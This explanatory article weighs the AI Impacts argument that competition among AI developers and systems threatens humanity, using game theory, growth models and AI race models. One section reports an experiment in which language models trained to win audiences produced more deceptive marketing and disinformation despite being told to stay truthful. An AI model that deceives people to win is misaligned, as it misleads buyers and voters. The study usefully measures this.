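# The AI Impacts argument that competition among AI systems and their users is an existential risk

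## What the AI Impacts page claims and what it leaves out

The argument from destructive multi-agent dynamics is one of several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. Competition may push companies, armies and AI systems into outcomes that none of them wants, as it does with rival states in an arms race. Advanced AI may make such situations more common or more severe, enough to threaten humanity's survival or its control over its future. Katja Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, set out the argument in August 2024 in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, an AI Impacts wiki page of a few hundred words ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

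AI Impacts is a nonprofit research group that Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. The group says it aims to better understand the likely effects of human-level AI, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Its staff also run large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, the lead researcher, has a background in philosophy and economics, and her interest in game theory shows in how the argument is built.

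The page is one of ten that AI Impacts summarizes in its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The multi-agent argument is eighth, between one about systems whose workings nobody understands and one about the sheer size of AI's effects. The list defines an existential risk as a prospect of human extinction or of a drastic limit on human influence over the long-run future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), covers the destruction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it still not completely clear what the notion means. The choice of definition matters here because competition among AI systems could end in a busy, productive world with no place for people, which would be a catastrophe by AI Impacts' definition but by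 Bostrom's only if the potential of intelligent life were also lost.

In the list's first argument, about competent non-aligned agents, humans build AI systems that have goals in conflict with human welfare and are capable enough to take control of the future. The multi-agent argument doesn't depend on such goals. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, competition among the owners could lead to an outcome none of them intended.

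The two arguments overlap. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, Grace and her co-authors add that even if people learned to give AI systems good goals, different parties would build systems with different goals, and the more successful kinds would spread. They see no guarantee that the safer kinds would be cheaper or more popular. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) warn against adding up the ten arguments' probabilities as if the dangers were separate, because the arguments often share scenarios and evidence.

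### Two premises and a pesticide

AI Impacts states the argument in two premises. The first is that competition "can produce outcomes undesirable to all parties". Selection pressure can do this by spreading whatever behaviour survives best, whether or not anybody likes the result. So can a contest with very high stakes, such as the one over nuclear weapons in the twentieth century, in which even people with good intentions do best by taking risks that endanger everyone. The second premise is that "AI will increase the intensity of relevant competitions."

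The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of how competition can hurt everyone in it. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it as a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects.

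One of AI Impacts' examples fits the model with some added assumptions. A company could switch to a less dangerous pesticide, but the switch would cost more, customers would go to a rival who kept the cheap one, and nobody would be better off for the company's restraint. Suppose there are only two sellers, A and B, and that, in invented figures, each earns 10 when both use the same pesticide. If only one seller uses the cheap pesticide, that seller takes 4 from the other. Each seller who uses it also pollutes the local water, which costs each of them 2.

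| | B uses the safer pesticide | B uses the cheap pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the safer pesticide** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
| **A uses the cheap pesticide** | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

A does better with the cheap product whether B uses the safer one (12 against 10) or the cheap one (6 against 4). The same is true for B. So both use the cheap product and get 6 each, though they would get 10 each if both used the safer one. This outcome, in the bottom right cell, is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

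Whether the pesticide example is a dilemma depends on whose water is polluted. If the damage falls downstream, on people other than A and B, the sellers get 10 each whether both use the safer product or both use the cheap one, so they face no dilemma. The example is then ordinary pollution, where some people profit by harming others. Grace and her co-authors define destructive multi-agent dynamics as situations where interacting agents produce outcomes "against their own interests", but they describe the pesticide case as making money "at the expense of others". These are different problems that call for different remedies.

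A harm large enough to ruin the players tends to remove a dilemma of this kind. In the same example, a seller who switches to the cheap pesticide gains 4 from the rival and loses 2 to the water, so the seller is better off switching. If the damage to each seller were 5 instead of 2, switching would be a mistake whatever the rival did, and both would keep the safer product out of self-interest. The dilemma can survive if the harm is spread over so many players that each one's share is tiny, or if it is only a chance of disaster that each player thinks worth taking. Any account of how competition leads to extinction must include one of those features, or players who do not understand what they are doing.

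Selection pressure can produce the same result without anyone reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes evolutionary versions of the game, in which players with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster. In the pesticide trade, sellers with scruples go out of business, leaving those without. Nuclear deterrence works differently. The players are few, they think hard about what they do, and none is eliminated for being too gentle. The danger is that each side's most sensible policy, such as keeping missiles ready to fire, exposes everyone to the consequences of a mistake.

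People playing the prisoner's dilemma do not always end up at its equilibrium, in which both defect. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Players who will meet again can punish and reward each other, which a single round does not allow. AI Impacts' first premise is only that competition "can" go wrong, which hardly anyone would dispute.

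### The missing steps

The list entry ends after its two premises, without a conclusion. Other entries include one; the entry on catastrophic tools, for instance, ends "Therefore AI development poses an existential risk to humanity." Grace and her co-authors do conclude, in the wiki page's opening sentence, that AI worsens these dynamics and "through this" endangers humanity. But neither the wiki page nor the list entry includes a premise about how bad the outcomes could get. Without one, the conclusion does not follow, since two premises of the same form would also fit smartphones or cheap air travel.

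A version in which the conclusion does follow needs something like these steps:

1. Some competitions drive the parties to outcomes that are bad for all of them.
2. AI will intensify some of those competitions, or start new ones of the same kind.
3. In these cases, fiercer competition makes the outcome worse.
4. At least one of the worsened outcomes could amount to human extinction or a permanent loss of human influence.
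5. Governments, companies and AI systems may fail to stop it while stopping it is still possible.
6. AI will not lower the danger from other competitions by as much as it raises the danger from these.
7. So AI raises the overall risk of existential catastrophe.

AI Impacts supplies the first two. The claim that fiercer competition makes things worse needs stating because it isn't obvious. Competition also lowers prices and exposes bad products, and more of it often helps the people who complain about it. Whether the parties can stop in time matters just as much, since the parties to a dilemma usually know they are in one and have strong reasons to look for a way out, through a treaty or a regulator.

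Whether AI's effect on competition raises existential risk depends on how much it changes the probability of the worst outcome, not on whether it worsens more competitions than it eases. AI could calm a thousand price wars and border disputes but still leave humanity in more danger by inflaming a single nuclear standoff. Most competitions have no effect on the probability of the worst outcome, whether AI worsens or eases them.

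### Three examples, one of them unfinished

None of the three examples on the wiki page shows that competition would do enough harm to threaten humanity. Grace and her co-authors introduce them as changes "not necessarily at a scale to risk humanity in any way".

The first is about shopping. Consumers today lack the attention to track exact prices, which leaves companies some room to treat employees better than they must. If AI tools made comparison effortless, companies' survival would depend more on offering the lowest price, and many workers might be worse off for quite small gains to consumers. The mechanism is clear and the harm believable, but it is less clear that everyone loses. Shoppers gain a little and workers lose more. Many people are both, so calling the result bad for all parties requires adding up each person's gains and losses across the two roles. The argument also relies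 on the unusual idea that inattention can protect people, and that a technology may do damage by removing friction nobody created on purpose.

In the second example, AI agents compete to do tasks very cheaply. The only competitive option might then be to use AI, and in particular AI systems "that do not have consciousness or", where the sentence breaks off. This is the most far-reaching of the three examples. If experience uses computing power and adds nothing to output, a market would tend to remove it from the systems doing the work, even if no buyer or seller wanted that. The example depends on whether consciousness does use extra computing power, which is unknown.

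In the third case, pesticides, AI makes an existing problem worse. Competition already forces companies to ignore some side effects. If AI gives every company a better way to profit at others' expense, competition may force all of them to use it. They would look for pesticides that work better, and also for pesticides whose harms are harder to trace to the company. This last point deserves more attention than the page gives it. Courts and regulators deal with polluters by finding out who did the damage, so AI that makes the source harder to find would weaken the institutions that normally keep competition from causing this kind of harm.

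### The counterarguments as AI Impacts words them

AI Impacts lists two counterarguments alongside the examples. One is that AI might worsen these dynamics on net, but "not obviously at a scale to pose an existential risk". Grace and her co-authors add, "We do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no one would be left to report a competition that had ended in human extinction. Still, it rightly puts the burden on those who expect competition to end in extinction to describe how that would happen.

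The other counterargument is that advanced AI "could also make destructive multi-agent dynamics better", and that "it is not obvious that this is a smaller effect". The first of two examples is a nuclear confrontation, where the equilibria may shift if one or both sides have AI agents to respond to attacks. This is an odd example of improvement, because the authors write that the shift may be "for better or worse". The second example has a clearer logic. Parties race hardest when they are unsure who will win, so better information about who is ahead can remove the reason to race. Researchers have tested this claim with formal models of arms races.

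The list of ten includes only one objection, that the direction of AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations is unclear. The more serious objection, about scale, appears only on the longer page, so people who read just the list will miss it.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong went further under a copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, arguing that competition is unlikely to be intense or lasting because a few similar companies hold most of the influence in AI. The commenter added that AI makes coordination easier. A system that reliably spots trucks in satellite images can help to catch violations of nuclear treaties, and an AI inspector with an open design could watch a weapons programme without leaking its secrets. The commenter also argued that natural selection may not matter much in AI technologies. The point about concentration counts against selection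 pressure, which works best among many competitors, but not against the nuclear kind of trap, which needs only two. The point about treaty inspection is the better objection because it addresses whether the parties can stop in time.

### How the text came about

On 26 January 2015, nine years before the wiki page, AI Impacts held a workshop with the economist Robin Hanson on multipolar scenarios, which Grace (2015), in *Event: Multipolar AI workshop with Robin Hanson*, described as futures with many similarly influential agents and no single winner who takes all. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* includes "Evolutionary dynamics bring an outcome that nobody desired initially" among the risks that participants thought distinctive of such futures. The list also includes the question of whether artificial agents could make and monitor commitments better than humans can, and how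 that would change competition, so AI Impacts had already raised both the argument and the best reply to it. Hanson is the only person Grace and Young name as having discussed the argument favourably, and they base this on a single sentence from 2001 about a growth model's implications for population and wages.

The competition entry in the 18 June 2024 draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* covered only selection pressure. Its second premise was that AI "may" increase the intensity of relevant competitions. AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, last edited on 15 July, uses the same cautious wording. A nearby passage in it mentions nuclear weapons as a case of well-meaning actors being forced into risks and refers the reader to the section on competition, but that section doesn't discuss them. By August, Grace and Young had added the nuclear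 case, and "may" had become "will".

Adding the nuclear case improved the argument because it introduced the one kind of competition that has plausibly come close to killing people on a vast scale. The change of verb is harder to defend, because no new evidence came with it and the caption to the entry's picture, of rabbits in Australia that bred until the government stepped in, still reads that powerful AI "may worsen" such situations. Grace last edited the multi-agent page on 9 August 2024. In a copy stored in April 2026, the sentence about consciousness was still unfinished, and the page still carried a notice that it was incomplete and under active work.

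### What the public made of it

While writing the list, Grace and Young also tested the arguments on Americans recruited through the online platform Positly. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, from September 2024, reports four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again. The first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

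The arguments barely changed people's estimates of the risk, and sometimes lowered them. When the text included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, for an average rise of about 1.3%. Grace and Young had counted the multi-agent, black box and large impacts arguments among their weakest. These three were roughly the least effective at raising estimates, although the argument from expert opinion did worse.

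This result can't settle whether the argument is good, because the samples were too small and some of the answers too strange. Five hundred people divided evenly among eleven texts is about 45 per text, and if two thirds of them kept their original estimates, each argument's ranking depends on about fifteen people who changed theirs. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The eleventh text was a control, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, though it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising estimates but third from the top for being compelling. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the survey post suggested that people found it compelling because it was a pretty good argument for its claim about music.

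## Does market competition produce outcomes nobody wants?

AI Impacts' examples of selection pressure come mostly from markets. In favour of the argument, AI Impacts quotes a single sentence by Robin Hanson, from a study of growth models in which competition among investors can lower human wages as computers get cheaper. Hanson states his assumptions, so a reader can work out who would gain and who would lose in such a future.

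### Wages in Hanson's model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* begins with a standard equation in which output depends on the general level of technology and three inputs: labour, computers, and all other capital, such as factories and roads. Ordinary computers complement human labour. For example, a spreadsheet lets an accountant get more done, which makes an hour of the accountant's time worth more. A machine intelligent enough to do the accountant's whole job substitutes for human labour instead.

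At first such machines cost too much to build, and people do all the work. Wages then rise with output per person, as they have in recent history. Meanwhile computer prices keep falling, and eventually a machine worker would earn enough to justify its cost. Investors then build machine workers until another one would earn no more than the same money spent on ordinary computers. To be worth buying, a machine must earn enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If interest rates are steady and prices fall at a steady rate, this required income is a fixed multiple of the price of a computer, so it halves when the price halves. A person doing the same work can't charge more than the machine, so human wages halve too.

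Hanson gives labour a share of .25 in production, other capital .5 and computers .02. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. While people do all the labour, output grows at this rate:

(1% + .25 × 1.5% + .02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − .5 − .02) = 4.3% a year

The first bracket adds up the outside sources of growth, which are better technology, more people and cheaper computers. Dividing by a number below 1 accounts for reinvestment, since extra output pays for extra capital, which raises output again. Once machines can do all the labour, labour's .25 moves over to computers:

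(1% + .27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − .5 − .27) = 45% a year

Hanson also considers a world where customers still insist on people for some services, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. If this exclusively human work keeps a 5% share, growth is slower but wages rise again.

| Who does the labour | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | 16 years | Rise by about 3% a year |
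| Machines can do all of it | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| People keep a share of .05 | 27 months | Rise by about 30% a year |

The bottom row is less favourable than it looks, because if labour's share dropped overnight from .25 to .05, wages would fall by four fifths and take more than five years of that growth to recover. Still, a small amount of work that only people can do reverses the long-run result.

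Hanson's remark that machine intelligence has "Malthusian implications for population and wages" refers to Thomas Malthus's theory that a population grows until its members can barely support themselves. In Hanson's model, the population that grows explosively is made up of machines. He adds that human income per head may still rise rapidly if people keep a constant share of capital. In the middle row of the table, wages fall to a quarter of their starting level in four years while output grows about sixfold, ruining people who live on wages and making those who live on dividends several times richer.

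Hanson's model is weak support for AI Impacts' first premise, which is about outcomes undesirable to all parties, because the owners of capital do very well in it. It is even weaker evidence about extinction. Hanson says that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive, so people with no capital and no other support could starve. But after those four years, only about 4% of output would be enough to replace everything that workers used to earn. Mass destitution would happen only if governments refused to make that transfer or lost the power to make it, and the model doesn't cover whether they would.

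Falling wages are also only one possible result of full automation. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) reviews the main models in a common framework. In nearly all of them, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can do the work. Wages can still be high, because a tiny share of an enormous output can be a lot of money. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise fast, because abundant machines make the remaining human contribution more valuable. If they are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate. If they are perfect substitutes and a scarce resource such as land also limits production, wages fall towards zero. Hanson's model resembles this last case, since its machine workers are perfect substitutes and its inputs have diminishing returns.

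Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with exactly the same skills as locals leave wages unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone, and immigrants with different skills raise locals' total pay, though some occupations lose. Robots can also hurt workers by drawing investment away from the tools that make people productive, which the comparison misses. Which effect is larger depends on the direction of technical change and the role of natural resources, and they say little can be known today about the long run.

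### The general form of the trap

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) made a much broader case against competition. He took the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Alexander describes "multipolar traps", in which people compete for one thing, such as profit, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade get ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Eventually everyone still competing has made the same trade, so nobody has an advantage and they have all lost what they gave up.

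One of the examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 if they all use one. A farmer who then switches off the filter earns $999 while the others drop to $699, which tempts them to do the same. Because each farm bears only a thousandth of the damage it causes, the farmers can end up losing all their profits, which could not happen to the two pesticide sellers.

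Life is mostly better than this logic suggests, and Alexander offers four reasons. When resources are plentiful, people can afford art and leisure without being driven out by rivals who do nothing but compete. Physical limits also restrain competition, since exhausted workers produce less and a sect trying to outbreed everyone is limited by the nine months each pregnancy takes. Competition itself often serves human values, because a coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers. People also coordinate through laws, unions and social disapproval.

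Alexander thinks technology may remove all four. Software can be copied in minutes, without the nine months a human pregnancy takes, and a fast-growing population of digital minds could use up any surplus. A plantation with robot pickers no longer needs to attract workers. If it finds a toxic pesticide that its customers don't know about, it no longer needs to protect their health either. Technology makes it easier for people to organise, but it also creates ways of trading that no government can trace, and a machine more powerful than everyone else combined could ignore any agreement the others made.

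The plantation argument is the most persuasive because it identifies a specific change. Markets serve people when sellers need them as workers or as informed customers, and AI could end the need for workers. Hanson's model describes the same change in equations. The surplus argument is more speculative because it depends on digital minds competing for resources for themselves, and on owners or governments failing to limit the number of these minds.

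Alexander's remedy is a single superintelligent AI that guards human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition permanently. This would end every race to the bottom, but everything would then depend on building that system correctly, because no rival would be left to correct it. A reader can reasonably accept his account of the problem and still find this remedy more dangerous than competition.

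### How selfish people have to be

Critics of the essay reply that its traps depend on people being wholly selfish, and that even a little concern for others would be enough to escape them. In the fish farm example, a farmer who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs 999 neighbours $1 each. To leave it on voluntarily, the farmer would have to value a dollar of a neighbour's profit at about 30 cents, so valuing it at 5 cents would not be enough.

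A small amount of goodwill does more when people use it to make rules. The farmers could draw up a contract that takes effect only if all thousand of them sign, with a fine for anyone who cheats. Signing carries no risk, and once everyone has signed, the fine makes the filter the cheaper choice even for a selfish farmer. Any one farmer can still hold out for a payment, and the contract needs a court to enforce it, but real fishing communities, trades and towns do solve problems like this. Alexander also lists coordination among the things that keep the traps in check. The dispute is about whether coordination will keep working when the competitors are faster, more numerous and harder to identify than fish farmers.

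Other critics defend competition itself. They argue that institutions decay, and that so far the only robust remedy has been rivals that replace them when they fail. A world government or a guardian AI would have no rivals, so nothing would stop it from decaying, and it might forbid the experiments through which people discover better arrangements. These critics add that billions of years of competition among living things produced creatures whose lives seem, on the whole, worth living. They expect competition to keep changing what our descendants value, and don't consider moderate change of this kind a disaster.

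The point about decay is a serious objection to Alexander's remedy, but it is weaker evidence that competition is safe. Failed companies and states can be replaced because their failures are local and others survive to take over. Throughout the historical record, competitors have also needed living minds to win, usually in large numbers. If machines without conscious experience could win instead, that record would be a poor guide to what follows.

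### Language models trained to win customers

Experiments can test part of this argument. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who read two versions of each message and chose one. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning messages. The other also taught them to predict what the audience thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages about new products, candidates and articles for falsehoods and other harms.

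Training helped the models win, and it also made the harm more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The best-known figures, from the paper's summary, are a 6.3% rise in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 7.5% means the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one. The increases in harm are relative, and most started from a low base. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and the share of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about 32 more misleading pitches in every 10,000.

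The summary also mismatches figures. It pairs Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14% increase in misrepresentation, but that gain came from imitating winners, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The other method produced the 14% increase, along with a 5.9-point gain in sales. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

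Two results are evidence against the idea that the models learned to lie because lying helps them compete. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive, by 57% with one method and 40% with the other, but hardly sold any better. Llama's social media posts won more attention while their disinformation fell, from 7.8% to 5.5% with the method that used the audience's thoughts. Training on an audience's preferences may instead make a model write more vivid and specific text, with some of the specifics invented. Competition would still be causing harm, but sellers could reduce it by checking claims before they publish, without losing many sales.

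El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness carries over from simulated customers to human ones. The test did not measure whether the false claims made the descriptions more persuasive, and no one spent money, received the product or left a review.

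Those omissions matter a great deal because reviews, refunds and lawsuits punish lying in real markets. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product listing didn't include silicone. A buyer would notice when the case arrived. The pitch could also violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an American law that bans deceptive sales practices. El and Zou designed their check for misrepresentation with that law in mind. A company whose AI invented materials would have good commercial reasons to fix it. The experiment is better evidence about elections and social media, where people who are misled have no product to inspect or return.

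### Tracing hidden harms

Competition is most dangerous, then, where people can't tell who harmed them, or that they were harmed at all. AI could make such harms easier to hide, as in the AI Impacts example of pesticides whose effects are hard to trace, but it could also make them easier to find. According to a reply to Alexander's essay titled *Moloch*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, technology brings more information as well as more power, and this can expose harms to buyers. A shopping assistant that compares every price could also compare test results, injury reports and suppliers' labour records. Regulators could use AI to search medical and environmental data for patterns that human inspectors don't have time to look for.

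In the shopping example, the outcome depends heavily on what information the assistant has. If it has prices but not working conditions, it adds to the pressure to cut wages. If it has both, customers who care about workers can easily choose products from decent employers, which gives those employers an advantage. Companies will publish their prices anyway, but few will volunteer evidence against themselves, so the better outcome probably requires laws on disclosure and testing.

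Better information does not free everyone from a trap. The fish farmers know exactly who is polluting the lake and still can't afford to stop alone. But tracing gives them proof that a court can use, which makes a fine for cheating credible. Tracing also allows punishment after the fact. A company can design a pesticide to escape current tests, but investigators can keep samples and retest them with better tools ten years later, and a company that expects this has less reason to sell the product. This deterrent works only if the company, or somebody else who can be made to pay, is still around when the results come in.

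## Does AI make arms races and crises worse or better?

An arms race has few competitors, who know one another and could in principle agree to stop. AI Impacts argues that high stakes can still push well-meaning rivals into dangerous choices, but that better information about who is ahead could remove the reason to race. Researchers have tested both ideas with models of a safety race, in which each party can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

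### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains less by reducing safety than it would if µ were low.

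A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | High enmity (e = 1, µ = 2) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5, µ = 1) |
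|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone knows every capability | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't judge its own strength has no special reason to take risks. In the high-enmity race, a team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. The zero-risk result depends on µ, however. If µ were 1 in that race instead of 2, both teams would cut their safety to one half, and the risk would be 50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was, but companies that constantly test their systems against their rivals' are no longer in it.

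A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a limit of 1. The stronger of two random teams has, on average, two thirds of the maximum capability. In the high-enmity race, this average capability is 4/3, so average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%. In the other race, the average capability is 2/3, so average safety is 4/9 and the risk is 56%.

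When everyone knows every capability, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that still keeps the second team from overtaking. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the second team must drop to 0.25 to catch up. Winning that way is worth 0.25 to the second team, the same as letting the leader win, which is worth half of 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, again up to 1.

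These two rules explain why publishing capabilities raises the risk in one race and lowers it in the other. Halving enmity doubles the safety that a visible lead allows, but raises the safety of a team that can't see its rival by only a third. Halving µ then halves the typical lead and the typical capability. With public information the two changes cancel out and the risk stays at 42%, but with private information it rises to 56%. When enmity is low, a leader who can see a wide gap can take more precautions, because the rival would rather lose than take a large risk to win. When enmity is high, publication does more harm by showing close rivals how close they are.

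More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams in the high-enmity race, the risk is 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% in the other two cases. These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and they don't specify how large it would be.

They also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. In their model of two states, decisiveness measures how reliably a small lead in performance decides the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 73% of the time at 10. In this model, public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with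 enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

Publication can lead two states to compete less if it shows that they are far apart, or to cut safety to get ahead if it shows that they are close. The second effect is weaker when chance will probably decide the race, because a close rival then gains little by cutting safety.

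Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated how many long-range missiles it had, and the United States, believing itself behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have removed that reason to hurry. But the Americans went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, long after they had learned that they were ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a wide and visible gap calms a race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 fits the argument better, because it showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they launched their own satellite four months later.

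AI Impacts' counterargument holds when the information reveals a wide gap between rivals, luck still matters a great deal, and the rivals could tolerate losing. It fails when a few nearly equal rivals believe a small lead will decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to become more decisive as a technology matures, so openness that eases a race in its early years could intensify it near the end.

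Real people may also take more risks when they learn that they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, worth one step of progress, and unsafe development, worth one and a half. Each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and when they had fallen behind. Both patterns come from an exploratory analysis, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one version of it. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about shared disasters.

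### Whether racing pays

The teams in these models choose how carefully to build AI, but they can't choose not to build it. Grace (2022) adds that option in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two sides each own 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1. A side that builds alone takes everything the other has. But if either side builds, there is some chance of doom, in which both lose everything. The table shows one side's average result.

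| Chance of doom if anyone builds | This side's choice | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Build | +9 | −1 |
| | Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | Build | −1 | −6 |
| | Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| 100% | Build | −11 | −11 |
| | Hold off | 0 | −10 |

If there is no chance of doom, the race to build AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does. If doom is certain, each side always does better by holding off. At a 50% chance of doom, each side does best by copying the other. Two sides that are both holding off then have no reason to cheat, so an agreement between them needs no punishment, only reliable assurance that the other side is holding off too.

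With Grace's figures, building AI alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of doom passes 45%. This high threshold depends on counting doom as no worse than losing one's wealth to a rival. If doom counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8%. A government that thinks extinction is ten times worse than defeat, and puts the chance of it at 10%, is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma.

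In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions could play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but they would be making a mistake. AI developers may likewise resemble cities that drag wooden horses through their gates for fear that another city will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace made a related point in a 2023 article for Time, arguing that the AI itself may win this race, unlike an ordinary arms race, which one of the sides can win.

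But each side acts on its own estimate of the chance of doom. The top rows of the table apply to a company that expects to keep control of its AI, and one such optimist is enough to start a race. Suppose one side puts the chance of doom at 5% and the other at 50%. The optimist builds regardless of what the other does. The pessimist then does better by building too (−6) than by holding back (−10). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, which makes this scenario more plausible. Personal rewards can have the same effect as optimism. As Grace points out in Time, most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a lot.

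Some economists treat the dilemma as built into international rivalry. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster, so the dilemma is assumed rather than shown. It may still be a fair description of how governments think, since defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than loss of control over AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the harm from uncontrolled AI and examines how great it would have to be for pausing to serve each state's own interest.

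A player can sometimes do better by going slowly even when the rival is racing. In one of Grace's models, AI that does not share its makers' goals has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work. The player can match the rival and have an even chance of coming first, or put everything into safety and certainly lose. If half the benefit of the player's safety work reaches the rival, putting everything into safety is the better choice, because that work makes the rival's victory much safer. This requires the rival to learn of the work and use it. Racing makes that less likely if, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts, it increases secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

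### Attempts to slow down together

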